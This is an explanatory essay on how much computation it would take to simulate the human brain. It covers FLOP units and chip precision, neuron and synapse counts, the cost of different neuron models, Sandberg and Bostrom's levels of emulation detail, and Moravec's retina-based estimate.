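# The computing power needed to simulate human behaviour, and how fast computing has grown

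## Computing power, brains and what it means to simulate a human

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to predict when machines will match people by treating the brain as a computer of a certain speed. They estimate how much computing it would take to do what a brain does, then extend the historical fall in the price of computing to find the year when a given sum will buy that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. The same method applies to simulating a town or country, which would take more computing.

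An old objection is that a fast computer does nothing useful without the right program. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both accepted this. Moravec answered that computer power set the pace for AI, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter to software. Without a further argument of this kind, the method estimates only when the hardware will arrive.

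### Units of computing

A floating-point number is a string of digits multiplied by a base raised to some power, as in scientific notation. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a speed, like miles and miles per hour. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, so it helps to check which one a figure refers to. The usual prefixes are tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18).

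Forecasts from before about 2000 mostly use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction may do arithmetic, move a number from one place in memory to another, or test whether two numbers are equal. An instruction also does far more work on some machines than on others, so there is no fixed rate for converting MIPS into FLOP/s. Anyone who compares an old forecast with a new one has to choose a conversion rate and justify it.

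### Number precision

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. More bits make the number more precise, but they need more storage and more circuitry per operation, so a chip performs fewer operations a second. Scientific programs traditionally use 64 bits. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* documents how AI developers have moved towards shorter formats and chips built for them.

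The effect on the headline speed is very large. These are the figures from NVIDIA's data sheet for one version of the H100, a chip for AI work:

| Number format | Speed on the data sheet (teraFLOP/s) | Speed without sparsity (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 | 34 |
| 64-bit, on matrix units | 67 | 67 |
| 32-bit | 67 | 67 |
| 16-bit, on matrix units | 1,979 | about 990 |
| 8-bit, on matrix units | 3,958 | 1,979 |

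From top to bottom, the same chip becomes more than a hundred times faster, and only part of that comes from shorter numbers. Some comes from matrix units (NVIDIA calls them tensor cores), circuits that only multiply and add blocks of numbers. "Sparsity", which lets the chip skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern, doubles the speeds again, according to a footnote in Manuals+'s *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a copy of the data sheet for a sister model. Even careful comparisons can include this doubling. Epoch AI puts the H100 at 59 times faster with 8-bit integers than with 32-bit numbers, but that figure (3,958 divided by 67) assumes sparsity, and on ordinary matrices the gain is about 30-fold. Across many chips, Epoch AI's average gain over plain 32-bit arithmetic is 11-fold for 16-bit numbers on matrix units and 13-fold for 8-bit integers.

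Differences in numerical precision between speed figures are easy to overlook. In a list of what computers could do in 2020, Carlsmith put NVIDIA's V100 chip at about 10^14 FLOP/s and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17. The V100 reaches that speed only with 16-bit numbers, while Fugaku's figure is a 64-bit result. Mixing the two matters little in a rough chart but would distort a trend line.

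Estimates of the brain's computing power should be compared with hardware figures at the precision that a brain model needs, which is probably low. Carlsmith collected estimates of how finely the brain's connections and voltages can vary. These range from under one bit to about seven, and he guessed that 8-bit operations would be adequate. Supercomputer rankings use 64 bits. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is rated at 0.317 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits and 20 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). A forecaster who needs 8-bit operations but uses the 64-bit figure understates the machine's speed 63-fold. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, this error makes the forecast date twelve years too late.

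### Peak and sustained speed

Theoretical peak speed is the number of arithmetic units multiplied by the operations each can do per clock tick and by the clock rate. Real programs run slower because the units spend part of their time waiting for data.

How far a supercomputer falls short of its peak speed depends on the program it runs. The TOP500 project, which has ranked supercomputers since 1993, times them on High Performance Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations and suits most machines well. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, has a peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s and sustains 2.198 on Linpack, about 80 percent. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* gives 1.809 out of a claimed 2.821 for El Capitan, in California. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a benchmark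 closer to programs that mostly move data. LineShine has the best HPCG result in the world, 0.022 exaFLOP/s, which is less than 1 percent of its peak.

Simulating a brain is more like HPCG than Linpack, since each cell sends signals to thousands of others scattered through the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists memory capacity and the links between chips, ahead of raw processing, as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal brains. It estimates that a mouse brain made of simplified neurons needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single top-end graphics processor can supply the FLOP/s but has only 0.288 terabytes of memory. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are adequate, so a computer with enough FLOP/s on his numbers may still have too little memory or communicate too slowly.

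### Running a system and training it

Most current AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a program runs the system on many examples and adjusts the system's internal numbers after each batch. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s could label 100,000 pictures a second with the trained system, but would have needed almost three hours to train it. Systems that learn by practice can need even more training compute. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, trained on about five million games against itself.

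Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to run a mind. Some later forecasters estimate the total number of operations needed to train one. Comparing the two kinds of estimate requires an assumption about how long the training run can last.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells specialised for passing signals. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, has about 16 billion, and the rest of the brain has fewer than a billion.

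A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites, and these signals push the voltage across its membrane up or down. When the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, where the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and shift the voltage of the next neuron. Modellers usually represent the size of that shift with a single number, the synaptic weight. The weights change with the recent activity of the neurons on both sides of the synapse, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of such changes.

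The number of synapses in the brain is less certain than the number of neurons. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15). Zanichelli and colleagues cite 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, for the neocortex alone, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. The round figure of 100 trillion that many forecasters use is low, and works out to a little over 1,000 synapses per neuron. Firing rates are even less certain. Recordings from human patients often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes per second, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

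Brains also signal in ways that these counts leave out. Some neurons exchange current directly through channels called gap junctions, some release chemicals that drift over whole regions, and the non-neuronal cells called glia may take part too. Studies of even small brains have not settled how much of this matters for behaviour. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020, Carlsmith could find no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025, models with simulated bodies reproduced specific behaviours.

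### Emulation, task performance and imitation

People who talk of simulating a human may have any of three targets in mind, and forecasters often slide from one to another.

The most demanding way to simulate a human is brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Their minimum standard includes nearly all of the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a variety of cell types and timing fine enough to follow spikes. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate, because how faithfully it predicts the real brain is measured separately. They reserve "simulation" for models that match outputs without reproducing how they arise. Others use the term more loosely. In Asterisk's *We Can,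 Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a "simulation" of a worm has to react to a poke or a light as the real worm would, and keep doing so over time, which is close to what Zanichelli and colleagues call emulation.

Matching task performance is a much less demanding goal. A machine has to turn the same inputs into outputs as good as a person's, by any method. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a software problem and writing working code within an hour, and reviewing a scientific paper within a week as well as an average reviewer. For this goal, the brain is evidence of how much computing power is enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge to learn how many are enough to span a river, though a better design might need fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel, the question of how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no clear answer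 until someone specifies what the bricks must do. Carlsmith thinks talk of the computing power "equivalent" to a brain has the same problem.

Imitating behaviour means producing the answers or actions that a particular person or group would produce, mistakes included. It therefore differs from performing a task well wherever people make mistakes. A pocket calculator, for example, does long division more accurately than nearly everyone, so it does not imitate them. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model (a program trained to continue text) that has learned from one person's diary. The model picks up the diary's statistical patterns and can write convincingly in the author's style and with the author's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible.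 An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there was none.

A diary holds far less information than it would take to pin down the state of the brain that wrote it. A faster computer does not help, because the missing facts are not in the data. The example therefore counts against any forecast based on the assumption that enough computing power to run a brain is enough to reproduce a given person. It is a weaker objection to imitation for more modest purposes. For predicting how a district will vote, a model with the right averages may be enough, and any one voter's childhood memories are of little use.

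### The choices behind an estimate

The computing power needed can vary greatly with what is being simulated, even within one author's work. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil estimated the brain at 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second by scaling up from machines that reproduce what brain regions do, but allowed up to 10^19 for a simulation at the level of personality.

The level of detail matters even more for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's rough figures run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of averaged groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

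The computing speed needed also depends on how fast the simulation must run. A simulation that takes a minute to work through one second of brain activity needs a sixtieth of the computing speed that a real-time one needs, but the same total FLOP. That pace is acceptable in a laboratory, where the human-scale runs that Zanichelli and colleagues describe were 65 to 578 times slower than real time, but it is too slow for a conversation. To play through a month of campaigning in an hour, a simulated electorate must run 720 times faster than real time.

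The budget is the easiest choice to overlook because it has nothing to do with brains. One forecaster may ask when a $1,000 computer will be fast enough, and another when a $1 billion computer will be. If price-performance is about the same at both scales, the larger budget buys a million times more computing, or about twenty doublings. If price-performance doubles every two years, their dates will be about forty years apart even if they agree on everything else.

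## Estimating the brain's computation from its neurons and synapses

The most direct way to estimate how much computing a brain takes is to count its parts, decide how much arithmetic a model of each part needs, and multiply. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, to separate it from estimates that start from the brain's performance, energy use or communication. In its simplest form the count has two terms:

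FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike) + (neurons × FLOP per neuron per second)

The first term covers delivering spikes to the receiving neurons, and the second covers computing when each of those neurons fires.

Many published estimates use only the first term. Carlsmith lists nine, published from 1989 to 2017, that range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, mainly because they use different assumptions about synapse counts and firing rates. All nine use the same method, so a flaw in it would undermine all of them.

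### Spikes and synapses

The synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten, from 10^14 to 10^15, and the average firing rate is about as uncertain. The best evidence on the firing rate comes from the brain's energy use, because spikes take a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he used low estimates of the energy per spike, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes usually record higher rates than Lennie's, but they may favour the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings can miss them. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per neuron per second, which, multiplied by the synapse count, gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

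Modelling an arriving spike takes at least one addition, in which the program adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The program does not need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or does not. Artificial neural networks multiply each weight by an input, but that input is a graded number, more like a firing rate, so it represents several spikes at once.

Real synapses are more complicated. A spike opens channels that let current through for some milliseconds and then close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike to model this. The chemical is also released partly at random, which a program can probably reproduce with little computation by drawing a random number. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike is enough to cover both. On these assumptions, simulating the delivery of the brain's spikes takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

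### What a neuron model costs

In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) counted the operations that eleven neuron models need to simulate one millisecond of activity, and checked which of 20 known firing patterns each model can produce.

The simplest model on his list is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps track of a single number, the voltage. At each step the program computes

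new voltage = voltage + input + constant − (leak × voltage)

and compares the result with a fixed threshold. If the voltage has passed the threshold, the program records a spike and resets it. The formula takes one multiplication and three additions or subtractions, so a step costs four FLOP plus the comparison. Izhikevich assumed one step per millisecond. A modeller who wants spike times accurate to a tenth of a millisecond has to take ten steps instead, at about 40 FLOP.

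The table applies his figures to 86 billion neurons and leaves out synapses. For the rows with several compartments, it multiplies his Hodgkin-Huxley figure by the number of compartments.

| Neuron model | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for the brain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire, 1 ms steps | 4 | 3.4 × 10^14 | Bursts, adaptation, delayed spikes, a variable threshold |
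| Leaky integrate-and-fire, 0.1 ms steps | 40 | 3.4 × 10^15 | The same |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 7 | 6 × 10^14 | Bursts, adaptation |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.1 × 10^15 | Individual ion channels, dendrites |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10^17 | The neuron's shape |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 5.2 × 10^17 | Most of the branching |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 million | 1.0 × 10^21 | Chemistry inside the cell |

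The integrate-and-fire neuron takes little computation to simulate because it reproduces few of a real neuron's behaviours. It cannot fire in bursts, respond later to a weak input than to a strong one, or slow its firing under a steady input, as the most common excitatory cells in the cortex do. Izhikevich called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, thinks that integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, adequately capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. Both could be right, since a missing firing pattern matters only if the brain uses it.

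Izhikevich's own model adds a squared term and a second variable for the neuron's recovery after a spike. These additions let it produce all 20 patterns using 13 FLOP. However, its parameters do not correspond to physical properties of the cell, so researchers cannot set them directly from laboratory measurements of, for example, a potassium current.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, has measurable parameters. Its four equations describe the voltage and the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels. Sandberg and Bostrom recount in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that calculating one spike originally took eight hours on a hand-cranked machine. The model has to follow the shape of each spike, which takes steps of 0.1 milliseconds at 120 FLOP each. It therefore needs 300 times as much computation as the least demanding integrate-and-fire neuron, though a factor of ten comes from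 the shorter steps.

All the models so far treat the neuron as a single point. A compartmental model divides the dendrites and axon into short pieces, each with its own voltage, and connects them like the parts of an electrical circuit. As a first approximation, Sandberg and Bostrom assume each piece takes as much computation as a whole point neuron. They assume about 10,000 pieces per neuron, roughly one for each synapse.

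These operation counts are approximate. Izhikevich assumed the simplest method of stepping the equations forward and counted each exponential as ten operations, but real programs differ. His ranking is also dated. After his paper, the belief that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is computationally prohibitive became widely accepted, according to Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020). Izhikevich thought a modeller could run only tens of such neurons in real time. A computer that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s can do the arithmetic for about 800 million, if its memory can supply the data fast enough.

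### A worked example

Suppose a brain has 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 10^15 synapses, the high end of the range. Each neuron fires once a second on average, and each arriving spike requires one addition.

- The neurons cost 3.4 × 10^14 to 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, depending on the step length.
- The synapses cost 10^15 × 1 × 1 = 10^15 FLOP/s.
- The total is 1.3 × 10^15 to 4.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

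With low-end estimates of 10^14 synapses and one spike every ten seconds, the synapses need only 10^13 FLOP/s, and the neurons account for nearly all of the total. With the original 10^15 synapses and 100 FLOP per spike, the synapses need 10^17 FLOP/s, and the choice of neuron model hardly affects the total.

Simulating the brain's neurons with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models requires 86 billion neurons × 5 compartments × 1.2 million FLOP/s, or about 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Synapses add 0.2% to this at one addition per spike, and even at 100 FLOP per spike they bring the total only to 6.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Using this still fairly crude neuron model instead of the simplest one raises the estimate by a factor of more than a hundred.

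A few H100 chips could in principle supply the arithmetic for the integrate-and-fire model of the brain, but they would have far too little memory. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes per synapse in a spiking network, half of them to record what the synapse connects to, so 10^15 synapses need 8,000 terabytes. That is about 28,000 times the 0.288 terabytes on a top-end graphics processor.

### Updating by the clock and by the spike

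The worked example assumes that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives there, and this assumption changes the answer more than any choice made so far. Many simulations instead advance in fixed time steps and update every synapse at each step, whether or not a spike has arrived.

If a program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, a synapse that receives one spike per second needs one update per second. If the program instead updates it at fixed time steps, it needs 1,000 updates per second with steps of one millisecond, or 10,000 with steps of a tenth of a millisecond. For 10^15 synapses at one FLOP per update, the totals are 10^15, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s. If the average synapse receives only one spike every ten seconds, the first total falls to 10^14 FLOP/s and the other two stay the same.

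The same trick does not work for neurons. A neuron with 10,000 synapses receives 10,000 spikes a second even if each of its inputs fires only once a second. A program that updates the neuron whenever a spike arrives therefore does as much work as one that updates it every tenth of a millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom show this with two formulas, in which N is the number of neurons, p the synapses per neuron, F the firing rate and dt the step length:

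Clock-driven cost = (cost per update × N / dt) + (cost per delivered spike × F × N × p)

Event-driven cost = cost per event × F × N × p

The computation per event includes updating the neuron and maintaining a queue of future spikes. With F at 1 per second, p at 10,000 and dt at 0.1 milliseconds, N / dt and F × N × p both equal 10,000 × N, so the two methods run at about the same speed. Both formulas count computation for synapses only when spikes arrive. In 2009, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues combined the methods in a cortical simulator that updated neurons at fixed time steps and synapses when spikes arrived. The worked example above assumes the same arrangement.

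Whether a real brain model can use this shortcut depends on what happens between spikes. A program can skip the quiet periods in an integrate-and-fire network because a formula gives the exact voltage at any later time. Other mechanisms, such as the current through gap junctions, continue between spikes, so a program may have to update them at every step. With one-millisecond steps and one spike per second at ordinary synapses, gap junctions would have to be a thousand times rarer than synapses to avoid dominating the computation. Ordinary AI hardware also tends to spend time multiplying by zeros, which cancels much of the saving. Carlsmith regards this waste as an engineering problem and counts no computation for quiet synapses, but he acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on this choice.

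The choice may also explain part of the gap between his figures and newer ones. Zanichelli and colleagues give a figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse brain of simplified neurons. If a mouse has 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human, as Sandberg and Bostrom assume, this scales up to about 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain, which is 20 to 80 times the total in the worked example. Updating 10^14 synapses every millisecond, at one FLOP per update, would also take 10^17 FLOP/s.

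### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom listed levels of detail at which someone might emulate a brain and roughly estimated the computing power each would need, without trying to settle on a single estimate.

| What the emulation follows | Number of items | FLOP per item | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
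| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical compartments | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables each | 1,000 per compartment per ms | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Small molecules in each compartment | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Proteins as well | 10^19 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^27 |
| Where the complexes are | 10^21 | 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
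| Single molecules | 10^25 | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Two of the rows contain slips, discussed at the end of this section. Finer models need more computing power because they have more items to follow and those items change faster. Simulating a single molecule's motion takes 10^15 steps per second, while simulating the average activity of a group of neurons takes 100. The jump to 10^43 comes mostly from these shorter time steps.

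In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, participants put the necessary level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and small molecules. That corresponds to between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, a range of seven orders of magnitude. The participants had come to a meeting about brain emulation, so they were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

The estimate in the spiking-neuron row is well above Carlsmith's whole range, although it describes much the same kind of model. Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection a thousand times a second and allow 10 FLOP for each update, whereas Carlsmith counts at most one spike per connection each second. Their goal of emulating the brain is also more demanding than Carlsmith's goal of matching task performance.

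### Learning, dendrites and glia

Carlsmith's mechanistic range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. It assumes that what happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. For working out when each neuron fires, his low figure assumes a trivial calculation every 10 milliseconds, and his high figure assumes a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model, which he considers more than enough. Learning, dendrites and the brain's other cells might push the total above this range.

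Learning is among Carlsmith's largest uncertainties because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it, so he looks at how much computation known learning rules need. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The standard method for training artificial networks works backwards from errors to adjust the weights, and roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not erase old ones. Carlsmith guesses, with little confidence, that it needs 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. He settles on at most 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which is within the range he already allowed for synapses.

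Many changes in the brain are slow, which supports a low figure. In two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5 percent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry many synapses. But some synapses strengthen or weaken according to whether one neuron fired a few milliseconds before or after another, and a program has to track that timing even if the synapse rarely changes. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might also tune its ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses. A count based on synapses would leave out the computation this requires.

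Dendrites raise a similar problem, because a branch can respond non-linearly to its inputs, for example by producing its own spike when enough of them arrive together. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape limits the extra computation. In Carlsmith's illustration, a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs first go to ten branches, each with its own non-linear function, the total rises to 1,120. Since a tree cannot have more such branches than inputs, the total in this example can grow at most about elevenfold.

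However, the argument assumes that the model processes every input at every step. In a model that computes only when a spike arrives, 1,000 inputs firing once a second need 1,000 FLOP/s. A hundred branches at 11 FLOP each, recomputed every millisecond, would need 1.1 million, over a thousand times more. Across the brain that comes to about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. Computing the branches could therefore raise the low end of the range despite Amodei's limit, unless a program can also avoid recomputing them at every step.

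Carlsmith finds less reason to worry about glia. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, though scientists long believed it had ten times as many. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, the total for cells would about double, which is a small change in a range this wide. One study also estimates that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Glia do take part in behaviour in at least one animal, the zebrafish. Its astrocytes, which are star-shaped glia, add up evidence that the fish's efforts are failing and then make it change what it is doing. A single human astrocyte may also influence about two million synapses, so modelling one could take more computation than modelling a neuron. Other chemical signals are mostly slow and affect whole groups of cells, and a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release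 one packet of these chemicals.

Carlsmith's median for this kind of model is around 10^15 FLOP/s. He says he did not choose the ends of his range on any strict principle or work out its components independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and added two orders of magnitude as a margin.

### How much detail a neuron needs

The best argument that these counts are far too low comes from a 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They took a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output from its inputs. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each predicted the neuron's spikes to the millisecond and almost 95 percent of the variation in its voltage. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, one type of receptor at the synapses, a network with a single hidden layer was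 enough. The difficulty therefore came from the effects of these receptors, which point models leave out.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about ten million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every simulated millisecond. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain, which is 20,000 times the top of his range. The 10,000-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron in the earlier table gives a similar figure of 10^21 FLOP/s by quite different reasoning. If the brain relies on this complexity, the estimates based on simple neuron models are too low by at least four orders of magnitude.

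However, the experiment gives only an upper limit on what that neuron needs. The researchers thought a smaller network would probably do as well. They also required very precise predictions, and much of that precision is unnecessary if the brain mostly uses average firing rates. Finally, the network was predicting the output of another computer model, which may not behave like a living neuron under natural conditions.

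A system can also be hard to predict without doing much useful computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as a supercomputer. To test how much useful computing a neuron does, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be powerful evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that it would work.

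Even the ordinary estimates may be much too high, because they may count parts at the wrong level. An engineer who did not understand NVIDIA's V100 chip might estimate its computing power from its roughly 2 × 10^10 transistors and its clock, which ticks about 10^9 times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, the engineer would get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip actually delivers. Counting neurons and synapses might produce a similar error. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that their activity follows only about ten independent patterns, perhaps because many unreliable cells do the job of one reliable component, a redundancy that a computer would not need.

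The analogy shows how such a count could go wrong, but not how far wrong the count for the brain is. The nematode worm does not resolve this either. Simulating its 302 neurons would take only about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s even if each were modelled with the seven-layer network, and one modern chip can easily supply that. The lack of a complete working simulation of the worm is therefore weak evidence about computing power. It is more likely due to a lack of data on how the neurons behave.

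Zanichelli and colleagues treat the necessary level of detail as an open question for experiment. They propose recording the activity, wiring and molecules of the same individual worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, building detailed models from the data, and testing which details can be left out. Until someone does this, much depends on whether an expert starts with a simple model and asks for evidence that it fails, or starts with the full biology and asks for evidence that some of it is unnecessary. For matching task performance, the range of 10^13 to 10^17 seems a reasonable starting point, with a real chance that the answer is higher. For emulating a particular brain, the higher figures deserve more weight, since details that do not affect how well a brain works may still affect what it does.

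### How to recognise a bad count

The most common mistake is to confuse how often a synapse receives a spike with how often it could receive one, or how often a program updates it. In 2005, Kurzweil estimated about 10^16 synaptic transactions per second from 10^14 connections with a "reset time" of five milliseconds. That requires each connection to act 200 times a second, over a hundred times the rate that Lennie thought the cortex could sustain. Kurzweil then multiplied by 1,000 calculations per transaction to reach his upper figure of 10^19. At one spike per second, the same reasoning gives 10^17. His rate would make sense for a program that updates every synapse every five milliseconds, but then every update would have to take 1,000 calculations, even when nothing happens at the synapse.

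The confusion can also make an estimate too low. Sarpeshkar appears to count 1,200 FLOP, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, each time a neuron fires. He assumes five spikes a second, which gives 6,000 FLOP/s per neuron. But the model also has to run between spikes to determine when the next one occurs, and running it continuously takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Some other method may be able to work out the spikes with less computation, but then the estimate should use the FLOP/s that method needs.

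Estimates can also go wrong when converting units. In 1996, Robert Freitas took 10^14 bits per second passing through the brain's synapses, divided by the 64 bits in a supercomputer's number format, and concluded that the brain runs at about one teraFLOP/s. The division makes no sense, because a single 64-bit addition cannot replace the operations of 64 separate synapses, each with its own weight. If each spike counts as one addition instead, his figures give 10^14 FLOP/s.

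Two rows of the table in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap contain arithmetic errors. As Carlsmith noticed, their figures for spiking neurons (10^15 connections × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second) come to 10^19 FLOP/s, not the 10^18 in the table. For electrical compartments, 10^15 compartments at 1,000 FLOP per millisecond come to 10^21 FLOP/s, not 10^22. They seem to have multiplied the FLOP per millisecond by 10,000 steps per second, although each step lasts only a tenth of a millisecond. An appendix to the roadmap gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for almost the same model, with 10^11 neurons of 10,000 compartments each, which is lower than the table's figure by a factor of about 8,000. But the appendix treats Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP per millisecond as FLOP per second. Correcting this gives 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the corrected table figure of 10^21.

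## Estimating the brain's computation from performance, energy and communication

Estimates based on counting neurons and synapses are right only if the modeller has chosen the right level of detail. Other estimates are based on what part of the brain can do, how much energy the brain uses, or how much information its parts exchange. The best known is based on the eye.

### Moravec's retina comparison

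The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball, and biologists understand it better than almost any other part of the nervous system. Like robot vision programs, it detects edges and movement. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used this overlap to estimate how much computing power is equivalent to a given amount of nerve tissue.

About a million of the retina's 100 million neurons, the ganglion cells, send signals down the optic nerve. Each one reports differences in brightness, across space or over time, in its own small patch of the image. Moravec treated each report as one detection of an edge or a movement. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to make such a detection, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.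 His calculation was therefore:

Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the 100 billion neurons he assumed. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time, so his figure is for matching the brain's performance on tasks, and quoting it as an estimate for emulation is a misuse.

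Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation". The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, found the original argument provocative and hopeful, but complained that it did not try to answer possible objections. Several objections apply, both to the retina figure and to the scaling.

### How much the retina computes

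People stop seeing separate frames at roughly ten images a second, but they can still notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, which might justify a figure five times higher. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps.

More recent models of the retina need far more computing. Carlsmith worked out how much arithmetic it takes to run two neural networks trained to predict when ganglion cells will fire. The network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on salamander cells needs about 22 billion FLOP/s to predict 2,500 cells, or about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. The one that Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell. For a million ganglion cells, these come to about 10^13 and 10^14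 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

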